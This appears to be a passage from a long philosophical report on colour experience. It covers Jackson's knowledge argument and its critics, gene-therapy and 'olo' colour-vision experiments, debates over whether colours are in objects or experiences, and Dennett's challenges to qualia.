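In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined a scientist named Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. She has learned all of physical science from black-and-white books and television, including everything that happens in other people's eyes and brains when they look at a tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson argued that if she learns something new when she sees it, physical science left something out.

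### The knowledge argument

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gives the argument two premises and a conclusion:

1. While she is in the room, Mary has all the physical knowledge about other people that anyone could have.
2. She still lacks some knowledge about them, since she learns something about them when she comes out.
3. So the physical account leaves out some truths about other people.

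"Physical" here covers completed physics, chemistry and neuroscience, along with the causes, effects and functional roles of every brain state, so the argument threatens functionalism too.

Any physicalist can accept that Mary learns about her own experience of red after she leaves the room, because she had none while she was inside. Jackson therefore made the premises about other people. Tomatoes had looked a certain way to them all along, and Mary did not know how they looked. Jackson also thought better reasoning would not have helped her, because on seeing the tomato she would not say that she could have worked this out earlier.

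Mary learns what colours look like and, at the same time, which colours other people see in things such as a clear sky. Martine Nida-Rümelin separates these two steps with another character, Marianna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas or pictures of the sky. She now knows several colours by sight, but if she looks at red, blue, green and yellow slides, she cannot tell which one has the colour that other people see in a clear sky until she goes outside.

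Paul Churchland objected that the argument seems to refute dualism as well as physicalism. If a dualist lectured to Mary about qualia over her black-and-white television, she would still learn something when she came out. Jackson replied that such lectures could give her the whole physical story but not the whole story about qualia. That is a fair defence, but it means that adding qualia to a theory would not help Mary learn from it what red looks like. Some philosophers therefore take the argument to refute the view that an objective description of the world could be complete, rather than physicalism.

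### Does Mary only gain an ability?

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary gains something, but deny that it is knowledge of a fact. On their view, knowing what red looks like means being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles still has to learn to ride one, and we don't conclude from this that the books left out a fact.

Earl Conee offers two counterexamples. In the first, a person who cannot imagine colours is looking attentively at something green, and surely knows at that moment what green looks like. In the second, Martha is very good at picturing shades that lie between shades she has seen. When someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, she becomes able to imagine it, but she doesn't know what it looks like until she does so. If Conee is right, a person can have either the knowledge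 of what a colour looks like or the ability to imagine it without having the other.

The example of the person looking at green is more convincing than Martha's, because Martha is so close to knowing that people may disagree about whether she does. Lewis could answer that the person looking at green can at least recognise the colour. But as Brie Gertler points out, people can recognise an experience of red by its quality because they know what red looks like, so the ability does not seem to be the knowledge itself.

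### Does she learn an old fact in a new way?

Most physicalists who reply to Jackson say that Mary gains new knowledge of a fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say he has not discovered a further fact about where anyone is.

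On this view, Mary already knew that people looking at tomatoes are in a certain brain state. After seeing a tomato, she can think of the same state in a new way, as "this experience", using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept. Only someone who has been in the state can form this concept, so no book could have given it to her. No amount of reasoning connects it to the scientific concept of the brain state, which is why physicalism can seem false even if it is true.

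However, knowing one thing in two ways usually involves two of its properties. People once knew Venus as a bright object in the morning sky and as one in the evening sky, without realising that they were seeing the same object. If Mary first knows a brain state by its pattern of firing and later by how it feels, then how it feels seems to be a second property, and Jackson can ask whether that property is physical.

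Brian Loar answered that a phenomenal concept refers to the brain state directly, not through a second property. Having the concept is just being able to recognise the state when you are in it. Levine, who named the explanatory gap, objects that this leaves out how closely the quality of red is present to someone thinking about it. Loar's account seems to show that physicalism is consistent with Mary learning something. But on his account, she still could not have learned what red looks like from science alone.

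### Would she be surprised?

Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything when she first saw colour. If her captors tried to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object, he thinks she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, because she would already know exactly how each colour would affect her. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, 82 per cent of respondents disagreed, saying that Mary would not know in the room what it is like to see red. But nobody has ever known everything physical about colour vision, so such judgements are weak evidence about what someone who did would know.

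Dennett later added RoboMary, a robot whose colour system is locked so that it registers only shades of grey. Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, sets out how she learns about red:

1. She looks at a tomato and records the state her own system goes into, which Dennett calls state A.
2. She builds a model of herself with the colour system unlocked, and finds the state it would go into, state B.
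3. She changes her own settings until she is in state B.

State B is the set of dispositions that seeing red would have left behind, not an experience of red. According to Dennett, because she has these dispositions, she now knows what seeing red is like.

Alter objects that RoboMary does not deduce this knowledge from the physical facts. He compares two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. One person proves it from Euclid's axioms. Another uses a device that puts their brain into the state of someone who knows the answer. Both end up knowing it, but only the first derived it. Dennett rejects the distinction between deduction and other clever ways of informing oneself, calling it "improbable and extravagant".

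RoboMary makes it plausible that someone could learn from a complete science how to put themselves into the state of knowing what red looks like. But Jackson's argument is about whether they could learn what red looks like from the scientific description itself, and RoboMary's success does not show that they could.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up the knowledge argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. He had come to think the case for physicalism was so strong that the argument must go wrong somewhere, and in *Mind and Illusion* he tries to identify the mistake.

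Jackson's answer uses representationalism. When a tomato looks red, he says, the experience represents the tomato as red, but the experience itself is not red. An experience can represent a property that nothing has, just as someone can believe in fairies when none exist. Mary therefore meets no new property when she comes out. She enters a new kind of representational state. It is richly detailed and immediate, it cannot represent a colour without also representing a shape and a place, and it affects her beliefs in a distinctive way. Knowing what this state is like means being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. Jackson had come to agree with Lewis and Nemirow, whom he had argued against in 1986.

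According to Closer To Truth's *Jackson's representationalism and the knowledge argument*, Torin Alter replies that even if the look of red consists entirely in how an experience represents things, Mary still has to work out from the physical facts what it is like to represent something as red. Jackson is confident that she could do this with a finished theory of representation, but he does not have one. His change of mind is therefore better evidence of how strong he found the general case for physicalism than of a mistake in the knowledge argument.

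Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, gives a different reason for the change. He says that Jackson stopped believing that experiences could exist without having effects. Robinson argues that the knowledge argument requires experiences to have no effects only if one also assumes that every physical event has a wholly physical cause.

### A colourless room is not enough

Evan Thompson (1992) points out in *Novel Colours* that Jackson's room would not keep Mary from seeing colours. She would still see them when she rubbed her eyes and when she dreamed, and changes in brightness can produce coloured afterimages. If years in the room destroyed her ability to see colours, she would not see any when she came out either. The story works better if Mary is completely colour-blind from birth and an operation later gives her colour vision.

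This does not defeat the argument, since a philosopher can change the story. The new version resembles the situation of real people such as the psychologist Knut Nordby, who studied colour vision although his cones had never worked. He wrote that his knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours really were. Nordby knew far less than Mary, though, so his report shows only that a scientist can know a lot about colour vision without knowing how colours look.

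### What blind people know about colour

People who have never seen can still know much about how colours resemble one another. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked sighted and blind people to judge how similar named colours are. The judgements of people blind from early life formed roughly the same circle of hues as those of sighted people. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues later found that blind and sighted adults reason in much the same way about why objects have the colours they do. For example, both groups judged that two fruits of the same kind are more likely to share a colour than two cars. The groups agreed less about the colours of particular objects.

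In 1992, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper tested people with red-green colour blindness. The participants arranged colour names in a nearly normal circle, but placed red and green close together when they judged the colours themselves. They evidently knew from other people that red and green are very different, although the two did not look very different to them.

So someone can know where red belongs among the colours without having seen it. This counts against the idea that knowing a colour's relations to other colours is enough to know how it looks. A structuralist could answer that blind people know only a rough map, while the relations that determine how red looks are much more detailed. But it is hard to see why more detail would help. A blind person who memorised the similarity ratings for all 4,371 pairs in Kawakita and colleagues' study of 93 colours would know more about how similar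 colours look, but apparently still not know how any of them look.

### What people see when their cones start to work

People with congenital achromatopsia are born with cones that do not work, so they see with their rods, in blurry shades of grey. Gene therapy can supply a working copy of the faulty gene. This treatment is the closest anyone has come to the operation in Thompson's version of the story.

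McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four people who had received gene therapy in one eye. None reported a dramatic change, and standard colour tests found no sign of colour vision. But all four said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different after treatment. Rods hardly respond to long wavelengths, so red objects look almost black to someone who has only rods, which makes a weak signal from the cones easiest to notice there. More sensitive tests showed that the patients could detect colour with the treated eye but not with the other, although they took a long time to find a coloured target.

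The patients struggled to describe what they saw. According to Eyes On Eyecare (2023), they said that red "glows differently, shines", or lies on another plane from its background. Drug Discovery News' *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* reports that one patient told McKyton it was "like a different dimension". None of them seems to have thought that this was what red looks like.

These descriptions raise a question that Thompson had asked about an imaginary case. If someone sees a quality that other people cannot see, why call it a hue and not a shimmer or a lustre? He answered that a hue must belong to a system of hues and resemble at least one we already know. The patients have a single new quality and no hues to compare it with. Other people have reason to call it colour because it comes from cones and appears with red things, but the patients could not have discovered this by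 attending to the experience.

The results do not show whether Mary would recognise red. The patients did not have her knowledge, and they probably saw a poor version of what she would see. ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* suggests that their rods may have interfered with the signals from their cones. A visual cortex that has gone without cone signals since birth may also be unable to use them fully, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports little sign that the cortex had adapted one to three years after treatment.

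Other trials have had mixed results. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex of two of four treated children, aged 10 to 15. In another trial, only 6 of 23 participants showed a positive response for colour vision, according to the review *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*. If a later treatment restores full colour vision, it would be worth asking patients to guess the names of colours before anyone tells them, much like Dennett's banana test.

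### Churchland's predicted afterimages

Unlike Mary, who has seen no colours, most people have seen thousands, and they might be able to learn from a theory what a few more look like. In 2005 Paul Churchland predicted afterimages in colours that no ordinary surface can have. He assumed that the brain represents a colour by three signals, for light-dark, red-green and yellow-blue, and that staring at a colour tires the cells involved, which shifts the next colour seen in the opposite direction.

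Suppose the red-green and yellow-blue signals are measured on scales where red and yellow are positive and green and blue are negative. Suppose also that no surface can produce a signal stronger than 50 in either direction, and that staring at a colour leaves a shift half as large as its signal, in the opposite direction.

| Stare at | Then look at | Signals from the second surface | Shift | Result |
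|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenish blue (−50, −50) | Orange | (50, 50) | (25, 25) | (75, 75), stronger than any orange surface |
| Blue (0, −50) | Black | (0, 0) | (0, 25) | (0, 25), yellow but as dark as black |

Churchland called the first of these "hyperbolic orange". The second is strange because surfaces that dark normally have no hue, and dark yellow surfaces look brown. He printed coloured patches so readers could test his predictions on themselves.

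A theory can predict a new colour correctly and still be wrong about how the eye produces it. The predictions depend on opponent cells of the kind Hering proposed, but Witzel's experiments suggest that afterimages come from adaptation in the cones. Hyperbolic orange fits that explanation. Staring at greenish blue makes the M and S cones less sensitive, so an orange surface then excites the L cones even more strongly relative to the other two. Yellow on black is harder to explain this way. A black surface sends little light to the eye, so changing the cones' sensitivity should make little difference.

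Mandik used the example against Jackson. He imagined Larry, who has seen all the ordinary colours, and Hyperbolic Mary, who has seen them too but also knows Churchland's theory. Hyperbolic orange will surprise Larry more than it surprises her. Mandik concludes that if people like Larry cannot foresee such colours, they should not trust their intuition about what Jackson's Mary could know. The warning is reasonable, but Alter replies that Mandik gives no reason to think Hyperbolic Mary could deduce how the colour looks from physical facts alone. Hyperbolic Mary can also start from the oranges she has seen, while Jackson's Mary has seen none.

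### Has anyone seen reddish green?

Hering's theory predicts that nobody can see a reddish green. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported that some people had seen one. They showed observers a red field next to a green one and used an eye tracker to move the image with the eye, so the border always fell on the same part of the retina. A border that stays still on the retina fades from view, and the brain then fills in the area. Some observers saw a fine pattern of red and green, but others said the whole field looked reddish green, or that they had no name for its colour.

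Vincent Billock and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2001 and made the two colours equally bright for each observer. Six of their seven observers reported colours such as reddish green or bluish yellow. The other observer's view went grey every time. Two people said they could imagine the new colours for a while afterwards.

Po-Jang Hsieh and Peter Tse disagreed in 2006. They asked people to hold their gaze steady until the border faded, and then to match the colour they saw. People matched it to ordinary colours between the two originals, so Hsieh and Tse concluded that "reddish green" was just a name for a familiar mixture. But they did not use an eye tracker to hold the image still, so they may not have produced the same experience.

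A match is better evidence than a description, since two people can describe the same brownish colour differently. A test would need to combine the two methods by showing people a stabilised image of equally bright colours and giving them a full range of colours to match it against. If no ordinary colour matched, Hering's claim about how colours look would be false, and so would Hardin's claim that the opposition of red and green is essential to them. Even then, reddish green would be a new mixture of familiar hues, which Thompson distinguishes from a wholly new hue.

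### Olo

Because the cones' sensitivities overlap, the brain normally never receives a signal from the M cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues tried to produce such a signal in five people (*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, 2025).

Fong and colleagues first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each viewer's retina and identified each one's class. They then filmed the retina in infrared light to track the eye's movements while firing about 100,000 tiny pulses of laser light a second at the cones they had chosen. The viewer saw a square of colour about as wide as a little fingernail at arm's length, slightly to one side of where they were looking. The researchers called the colour of pure M-cone stimulation "olo".

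They did not stimulate the M cones alone. By their estimate, only a third of the light that the cones captured stayed in the target cells, and the rest went to nearby cones. One viewer's retina had 60 per cent L cones, 32 per cent M and 8 per cent S. If 100 units of light are aimed at the M cones in that retina, with 33 staying on target and 67 spreading evenly over all the cones, each M cone receives about two and a half times as much light as each L cone.

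The viewers made 222 colour matches, including matches to other colours. To match olo with nearly pure light from an adjustable laser, all of them had to add white light to olo, which means that olo was more saturated than the laser light. The closest laser light had a wavelength between 501 and 512 nanometres, which gives the most saturated teal that ordinary light can produce. Viewers rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the laser light. They called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue".

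When Fong and colleagues aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, the square went back to the laser's ordinary colour. In a separate test, viewers could tell which way a red line pointed on an olo background, but could only guess when the pulses missed their targets. These controls make it very likely that the effect depended on which cones the laser stimulated. However, the sample is small, and three of the five viewers had co-written the paper and knew its purpose. The square's colour was also sometimes uneven, and viewers were told to match the part that looked least like the laser's own colour, which would favour the most extreme matches.

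John Barbur, a vision scientist in London, told the *Guardian* that olo was not a new colour but a more saturated green. He and Fong's team disagree less than it seems. The matches are good evidence that no ordinary light looks exactly like olo, so olo is a new colour if every distinguishable combination of hue, saturation and lightness counts as a separate colour. But it is not a new hue, which Thompson says must not be reddish, greenish, yellowish or bluish, because the viewers readily called olo a green or a blue-green.

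Earlier experiments on single cones gave only a rough idea of what olo would look like. Stimulating an M cone usually produced white, but sometimes green or blue. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, found that a spot of light on two cones looked like an average of what each produced alone. Someone might have guessed from these results that olo would be blue-green, but could hardly have guessed how intense it would be. Ren Ng, who helped to lead the olo experiment, told the *Guardian* that his team had predicted an unprecedented colour signal but did not know what the brain would do with it.

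### Locating a colour and knowing its look

David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could picture the missing shade. Alter agrees that a person could probably work out what it looks like from the shades on either side. Olo is a little harder to imagine because it lies beyond the colours people know, but a reader who has seen a very saturated teal can try to imagine a stronger one and will probably come fairly close.

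In both cases the theory locates the colour among other colours, and the person imagines how it looks by drawing on memories of nearby ones. Mary, who knows only black, white and grey, has no such memories. If someone told her that olo is a blue-green more saturated than any laser light, she would understand where it belongs, just as a blind person might, but she would not know how it looks. So a successful prediction like Churchland's shows that a theory has the relations between colours right, but not that it could convey the look of a colour to someone who has seen nothing like it.

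Jackson's second example applies the question to people with normal vision. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look as different to him as yellow and blue do to us, because he sees a hue that nobody else can see. According to Thompson, science could establish that Fred has a fourth kind of cone, that his colours vary in four dimensions, and which lights he can distinguish. If his hues come in opposite pairs, he may also see mixtures of three hues at once. Fred could tell us whether his new hue is warm or cool. Thompson thinks these are all facts about what Fred's experience is like, and that anyone who insists there is a further fact is probably assuming that colours have simple, intrinsic qualities unrelated to anything else.

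This is a good criticism of the thick sense of "qualia", but we can state what is missing using only the thin sense. A person with red-green colour blindness could learn all the corresponding facts about other people's colour vision and still not know how red looks to those people. Thompson accepts that this is true of current science, but replies that nobody can say in advance what a complete science would include. This reply leaves open whether a future theory could do better, but does not indicate how.

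Fong and colleagues hope to use their method to imitate a fourth kind of cone. Gene therapy has already given adult squirrel monkeys a third kind, after which they behaved as if they had three-dimensional colour vision, but monkeys cannot describe what they see, as a human volunteer could. If the method worked, scientists could test their predictions about which lights the volunteer could tell apart and how the new colours would relate to the old ones. The volunteer might report a hue that did not resemble red, yellow, green or blue, but people who read the report would know only as much about how it looks as a colour-blind reader knows about how red looks.

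## Are colour qualities in objects rather than in experiences?

Jackson described Mary as learning about other people's experiences when she sees her first tomato. Byrne finds this a little contrived. He imagines her exclaiming that she never thought red things were like that, which sounds like a discovery about red things. If the quality she discovers belongs to the tomato rather than to her brain, neuroscientists have not left it out of their account of the brain.

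In 1623, Galileo wrote that colours, tastes and smells "reside only in the consciousness", and many vision scientists still agree with him. Palmer, for example, calls colour a psychological property of our experiences. In *Colour and consciousness*, Sundström (2007) quotes the philosopher David Armstrong, who wanted to reverse Galileo's programme and "put these qualities back into the physical world again".

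### Looking for the redness in an experience

The main evidence for Armstrong's side is what philosophers call the transparency of experience. Gilbert Harman and Michael Tye point out that if you look at a ripe tomato and try to attend to your experience of it, the only redness you find is the tomato's. Byrne and Hilbert think that people who put colour in the mind often confuse an experience with what it represents. Like Jackson in his later work, they hold that an experience can represent redness without being red, just as the word "red" can.

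Hallucinations seem to count against the view that colour qualities are in objects, because someone can see red when nothing red is there. Pautz's *How Does Colour Experience Represent the World?* describes a woman who seems to see a tomato because she has Charles Bonnet syndrome, which causes vivid hallucinations. Many philosophers used to say that someone like her is aware of a red, round mental image, called a sense datum. Representationalists say that there is no such image. They say her experience represents something red and round in front of her, and that it is wrong, as a belief can be. The experience itself need not be red or round, just as a hallucination of an oasis is not an oasis.

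Representationalists conclude that what an experience represents fixes what it is like, so two experiences that differ in what they are like must represent different things. This claim goes further than the observation about the tomato. Sundström points out that a shift of attention might change what an experience is like without changing what it represents. Failing to find a quality also doesn't prove that it is absent. Levine thinks that the experience has a "subjective colour" in addition to the tomato's colour. The observation is a good reason not to assume that experiences have such qualities, but a weaker reason to conclude that they don't. It also leaves open whether the tomato is red or only looks red.

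### Colours as ways of reflecting light

Byrne and Hilbert argue that tomatoes really are red, and that their redness is a way of reflecting light. A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Reflectance helps cause our experiences of colour, it stays the same when you carry a tomato from a sunny garden into a kitchen, and a visual system could plausibly estimate it from cone signals.

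Metamers make it impossible to identify each shade with a single reflectance. The table compares two surfaces, first in light with 1,000 photons at each wavelength and then in light with twice as many at 630 nanometres. It uses the invented cone sensitivities from earlier in the report.

| Surface | Reflects | L, M, S in even light | L, M, S in redder light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% at 580 nm | 36, 24, 0 | 36, 24, 0 |
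| B | 20% at 550 nm and 40% at 630 nm | 36, 24, 0 | 52, 28, 0 |

In even light, surfaces A and B look the same, although they reflect no wavelengths in common. Byrne and Hilbert reply that colours are types of reflectance, and that each type includes many different reflectances. They needed types anyway, because two purple things usually have different reflectances. They define hues by the light a surface would reflect under light that is equally strong at every wavelength, so on their account A and B have the same hue.

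A physicist would have no reason to group these reflectances together. Byrne and Hilbert accept this, but they deny that it makes colours subjective. Rubies would have reflected light in the same way if humans had never evolved. Whether a surface has one of these reflectances is a fact about the surface, even if only creatures with eyes like ours would care about the grouping.

Traffic lights are red without reflecting much light, so Byrne and Hilbert extend the account to all the light leaving a surface, as a proportion of the light reaching it. Suppose a lamp emits 50 units and reflects a tenth of what falls on it. In 100 units of light the proportion is 60 per cent, and in 1,000 units it is 15 per cent. Because the proportion varies in this way, they define a lamp's colour relative to a specified light, but the lamp keeps that colour whatever light it is actually in.

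### Why blue is more like purple than like green

Reflectances do not seem to resemble one another in the way hues do. Pautz compares typical reflectance curves for a purple, a blue and a green object. The blue object's curve looks, if anything, more like the green object's than the purple object's, but the colour blue is more like purple than green. The curves also contain nothing that corresponds to the difference between unique hues and mixtures such as orange. Hardin concluded that colours cannot be physical properties of objects.

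Byrne and Hilbert answer that vision represents each surface as having amounts of four magnitudes, reddishness, yellowishness, greenishness and bluishness, and represents its hue as the proportions between them. In their simplified version, L − M gives the amount of red if it is positive and of green if it is negative. Similarly, (L + M) − S gives the amount of yellow or blue. Here are three surfaces with invented cone totals:

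| L, M, S in even light | L − M | (L + M) − S | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 120 | 20 | −20 | half red, half blue (purple) |
| 40, 40, 120 | 0 | −40 | all blue |
| 40, 60, 100 | −20 | 0 | all green |

On this account, a unique hue has one magnitude and a mixed hue has two. Blue is more like purple than like green because blue and purple surfaces share a magnitude, while blue and green surfaces do not. Since the magnitudes belong to surfaces, the structure of the hues does too.

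But the formulas do not fit real colours. Raising the S-cone signal while keeping L − M neutral makes a light look purple, so the surface in the middle row would probably not look pure blue. Byrne and Hilbert say they are simplifying. Better weights for the three cone classes might put the hues in the right places, but researchers would have to find those weights by asking people which surfaces look pure. Byrne and Hilbert also cite people's ability to estimate how much red and yellow a colour contains. This is weak evidence that vision represents these four magnitudes in particular, since people do just as well with a different set of four hues.

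Pautz objects that the answer works only for colour. The chemicals citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, while R-carvone smells minty. Yet R-limonene is closer in molecular structure to R-carvone than to citral, and there are no agreed basic smells to serve as counterparts to the four magnitudes. In both cases, he argues, the likeness comes from our neural responses.

Pautz supports this with an imaginary pair, Maxwell and Twin Maxwell, whose communities evolved differently. Both look at a purple grape, a blue ball and a green leaf. Each man's brain responds to the grape and the leaf exactly as the other's does, but their responses to the ball differ, although the same type of reflectance causes both. Maxwell's response to the ball resembles his response to the grape, and he sorts the ball with the grape, while Twin Maxwell's response resembles his response to the leaf, and he sorts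 the ball with the leaf. Pautz concludes that the ball looks blue to Maxwell and greenish to his twin. If the look of a colour depended only on which reflectance the brain was detecting, the ball would look the same to both.

Pautz relies on the recordings and scans by Bohon and colleagues and by Brouwer and Heeger, which show only a correlation. But the twins' behaviour also supports his conclusion, because it would be strange if the ball looked just as blue to someone who always treated it as a kind of green. The case is a serious problem for the claim that reflectance alone fixes how a colour looks, but less of a problem for the claim that balls are coloured, since the brain might determine which of an object's colours a person sees.

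### Whose green is the pure one?

Hurvich and colleagues found that people choose quite different lights as pure green. A light 15 nanometres to either side of a person's choice looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Hardin asked which painted chip is pure green if two people with normal colour vision pick different ones.

Byrne and Hilbert think that when two people see the same object as different shades, at most one of them is right, and that most people are slightly wrong about most exact shades. They do not find this alarming, because people still see green things as green. They compare it with aniseikonia, a fairly common condition in which the two eyes form images of different sizes, so that people misjudge whether a surface faces them squarely, yet nobody concludes from this that surfaces have no orientation.

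But we can check a surface's orientation with instruments, and we have no such check for pure green. Byrne and Hilbert concede that we have no good reason to say of any particular chip that it is pure green, but reply that we may still have reason to think that some chip is, just as a detective can know that Professor Plum was murdered without knowing who did it. The comparison is of limited help because the detective has Plum's body as evidence of the murder. It is not clear what could be similar evidence that some chip is pure green, since we can only go by how chips look, and observers with equally good eyesight disagree.

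Byrne and Hilbert are more permissive about other species. Goldfish and people may see different colours on the same surface and both be right, because one surface belongs to many types of reflectance. Cohen (2009), in *The Red and the Real*, allows many more such cases. He argues that colours are relations between objects, viewers and conditions, so a chip can be pure green for you and bluish green for your colleague without either of you being wrong. His view implies that every object has a great many colours.

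In *The Metaphysics of Color*, Watkins and Shech (2025) defend objective colours without deciding who sees pure green correctly. They distinguish locating a colour, saying where it belongs among the hues, from matching it. Suppose Susan sees two painted walls as slightly purple and John sees them as slightly blue. They disagree about where the colour belongs, but both can see that the walls match and can confirm it by comparing the walls side by side in different lights. Watkins and Shech think this is enough to show that the walls share an objective colour. They object that Cohen cannot easily explain the agreement, because on his view Susan and John are talking about different relations.

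As the dispute over the cinema projectors showed, people with different cones also disagree about which colours match. Watkins and Shech answer this by adopting a standard under which two objects have exactly the same colour only if no human observer could see a difference between them in any light in which people view things. Anyone who does see a difference has noticed something real that the others missed. By this standard, surfaces A and B differ in colour, contrary to Byrne and Hilbert's account, because redder light reveals a difference.

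This is a better defence of objective colour than saying that someone sees pure green correctly. But it does less to show that the look of a colour is outside the mind. The walls have one exact colour but look purplish to Susan and bluish to John, so that colour does not determine how they look. Because Watkins and Shech try to stay neutral between theories of perception, they do not say what makes the two looks different.

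### Colours that nothing has

A representationalist can accept the objections to reflectance and still deny that experiences are coloured. On the view that Pautz calls irrealist representationalism, your experience represents a tomato as having a simple red quality, but nothing has that quality. On this view, evolution gave us the error because it helps us tell objects apart. The view differs from illusionism about qualia, which is about the properties of experiences rather than of objects.

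Pautz argues by elimination that nothing has the colours we experience. If colours are not types of reflectance, a realist might say that they are simple properties that objects have in addition to their physical ones. Colin McGinn proposes a version of this view in which an object has a simple colour just because it normally looks that colour to some perceivers. Pautz objects that this requires a basic law of nature that serves only to make the world match our experiences. He thinks it is simpler to suppose that the brain represents colours that nothing has.

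Many scientists reach a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. They reason that reflectance and the physics behind it fully explain why the tomato looks red, so its colour adds nothing to the explanation. Byrne and Hilbert reply that this assumes colour is something other than reflectance, which is the point in dispute.

The irrealist also has to explain how a brain can represent a quality that nothing has ever had. Pautz compares this to hallucinating a shape you have never seen, which would be possible even if nothing had that shape, and asks why colour should be different. But a new shape can be built out of familiar lengths and angles, whereas the red in question is supposed to be simple. Pautz suggests that a better understanding of the brain's code might make this less mysterious. If so, the irrealist needs neuroscientists to explain why one brain state represents red and another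 orange, which is close to what Levine asked for.

### Does the explanatory gap close or move?

Byrne imagines a world whose philosophers worry about colour as much as ours worry about consciousness. That world's Levine can imagine a cucumber's surface properties accompanying red as easily as an apple's. Its Jackson says that Mary has learned all the physical facts about tomatoes but still does not know what redness is like. Byrne thinks these arguments are as good as the originals, so putting colour in objects does not by itself remove the explanatory gap.

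He does think it removes the gap between experience and the brain. If transparency is right, all you learn from introspecting on an experience of red is that it is an experience of *this* colour. If all you knew about a word was that it refers to cheese, you would have no reason to think it could not be written in chalk. Similarly, knowing only what an experience represents gives you no reason to think it could not be a brain process. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that experience is strange because red is strange, but it depends on introspection revealing nothing else, which the tomato observation did not establish. It also does not explain why a brain process that represents a colour should be conscious.

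Sundström thinks the remaining problem is of a different kind. He compares the problem of colour to a bank robbery in which every suspect is in custody but none fits the description of the person who fired the shot. We have a clear idea of what colours are like, and none of a tomato's physical properties seems to fit it. He thinks consciousness is more like a human heart found in a public bin, because we know too little about it to rule much out. On this view, it is too early to say either that neuroscientists will close the gap or that they cannot.

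Sarıhan (2023), in *Deflating the Hard Problem of Consciousness by Multiplying Explanatory Gaps*, accepts that moving colours into objects leaves two explanatory gaps, one for objects and one for experience. If colour is the simple quality it appears to be, nobody can derive an object's colour from its physical properties. And even if tomatoes have that quality, we can still imagine someone whose brain detects it perfectly but who experiences green, or nothing at all. Sarıhan welcomes this result, because consciousness would seem almost mystical if it were the only thing in nature that we could not derive from physics. If the colours and sounds of objects raise the same difficulty, consciousness is one puzzle among many, and an evolved species like ours should expect some things to be beyond its understanding.

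Sarıhan also argues that the gaps in objects are less puzzling than a gap in the brain. Brain states are all built from a small range of electrical and chemical properties, so it is hard to see how they could give rise to qualities as different as colour and sound. Light and vibration at least differ from each other. This may help with the difference between seeing and hearing, but not with Levine's example, because red and green surfaces both reflect light. Sarıhan allows that differences between brain states might explain differences within one sense about as well as differences between objects do.

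The argument that consciousness is less special may make people feel less puzzled, which Sarıhan distinguishes from closing the gap. But the argument gives no reason to believe in the additional gaps. Someone who accepts Byrne and Hilbert's theory would say that the tomato's surface has no further quality to explain.

Sarıhan proposes "imperfect realism" to defend the further quality against disagreements like the one over pure green. On this view, objects really have colours, but people may rarely see them correctly. Perhaps only one of the many reflectances that look a certain shade of red really goes with that shade, and perhaps nobody can ever find out which. No result in colour science could then count against the view. But a tomato's true colour may be as impossible to check as the private qualia it was meant to replace.

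## Is it enough to explain why people believe in qualia?

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett complains that nobody can check private qualia, not even the person who has them. The title comes from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, which defines "to quine" as to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant. Dennett thinks rigorous arguments work only on well-defined ideas and that the everyday idea of qualia is poorly defined, so he uses fifteen short thought experiments to weaken the reader's confidence in it.

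### Changed colours or changed memories?

Suppose a cable could carry Ana's visual experience into Ben's brain. With his eyes shut, Ben correctly describes everything Ana is looking at, except that he reports a yellow sky and red grass. A technician turns the plug around, and Ben now reports a blue sky and green grass. Only Ana's and Ben's reports could show which way round the plug should go, so even a perfect cable would not reveal whether they experience colours the same way.

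A comparison within one person, as in Block's story about surgery, seems to avoid this problem. Someone who wakes up to find that grass looks red has apparently discovered a change in their own qualia. But Dennett points out that a surgeon could have caused the discovery in two ways:

- by reversing the signals in an early pathway such as the optic nerve, so that grass really does look different;
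- by leaving that pathway alone and altering the connections through which the brain compares today's colours with remembered ones, so that grass looks as it always did but strikes the person as wrong.

The person would be equally startled in both cases and could not tell from their experience which operation the surgeon had performed, even though only one operation changed their qualia. Dennett argues that people who knew their qualia directly would be able to tell the difference.

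Against this, de León (1997), in *The Qualities of Qualia*, argues that direct awareness only ever meant awareness of how things look now. Comparing today's green with yesterday's takes memory, and everyone accepts that memory can fail. That seems right. Dennett had considered a similar answer, and asked what the point is of claiming to know how things are with you now if nothing follows about what has changed. But after either operation, this knowledge still lets the person tell that a tomato and a lime look different from each other.

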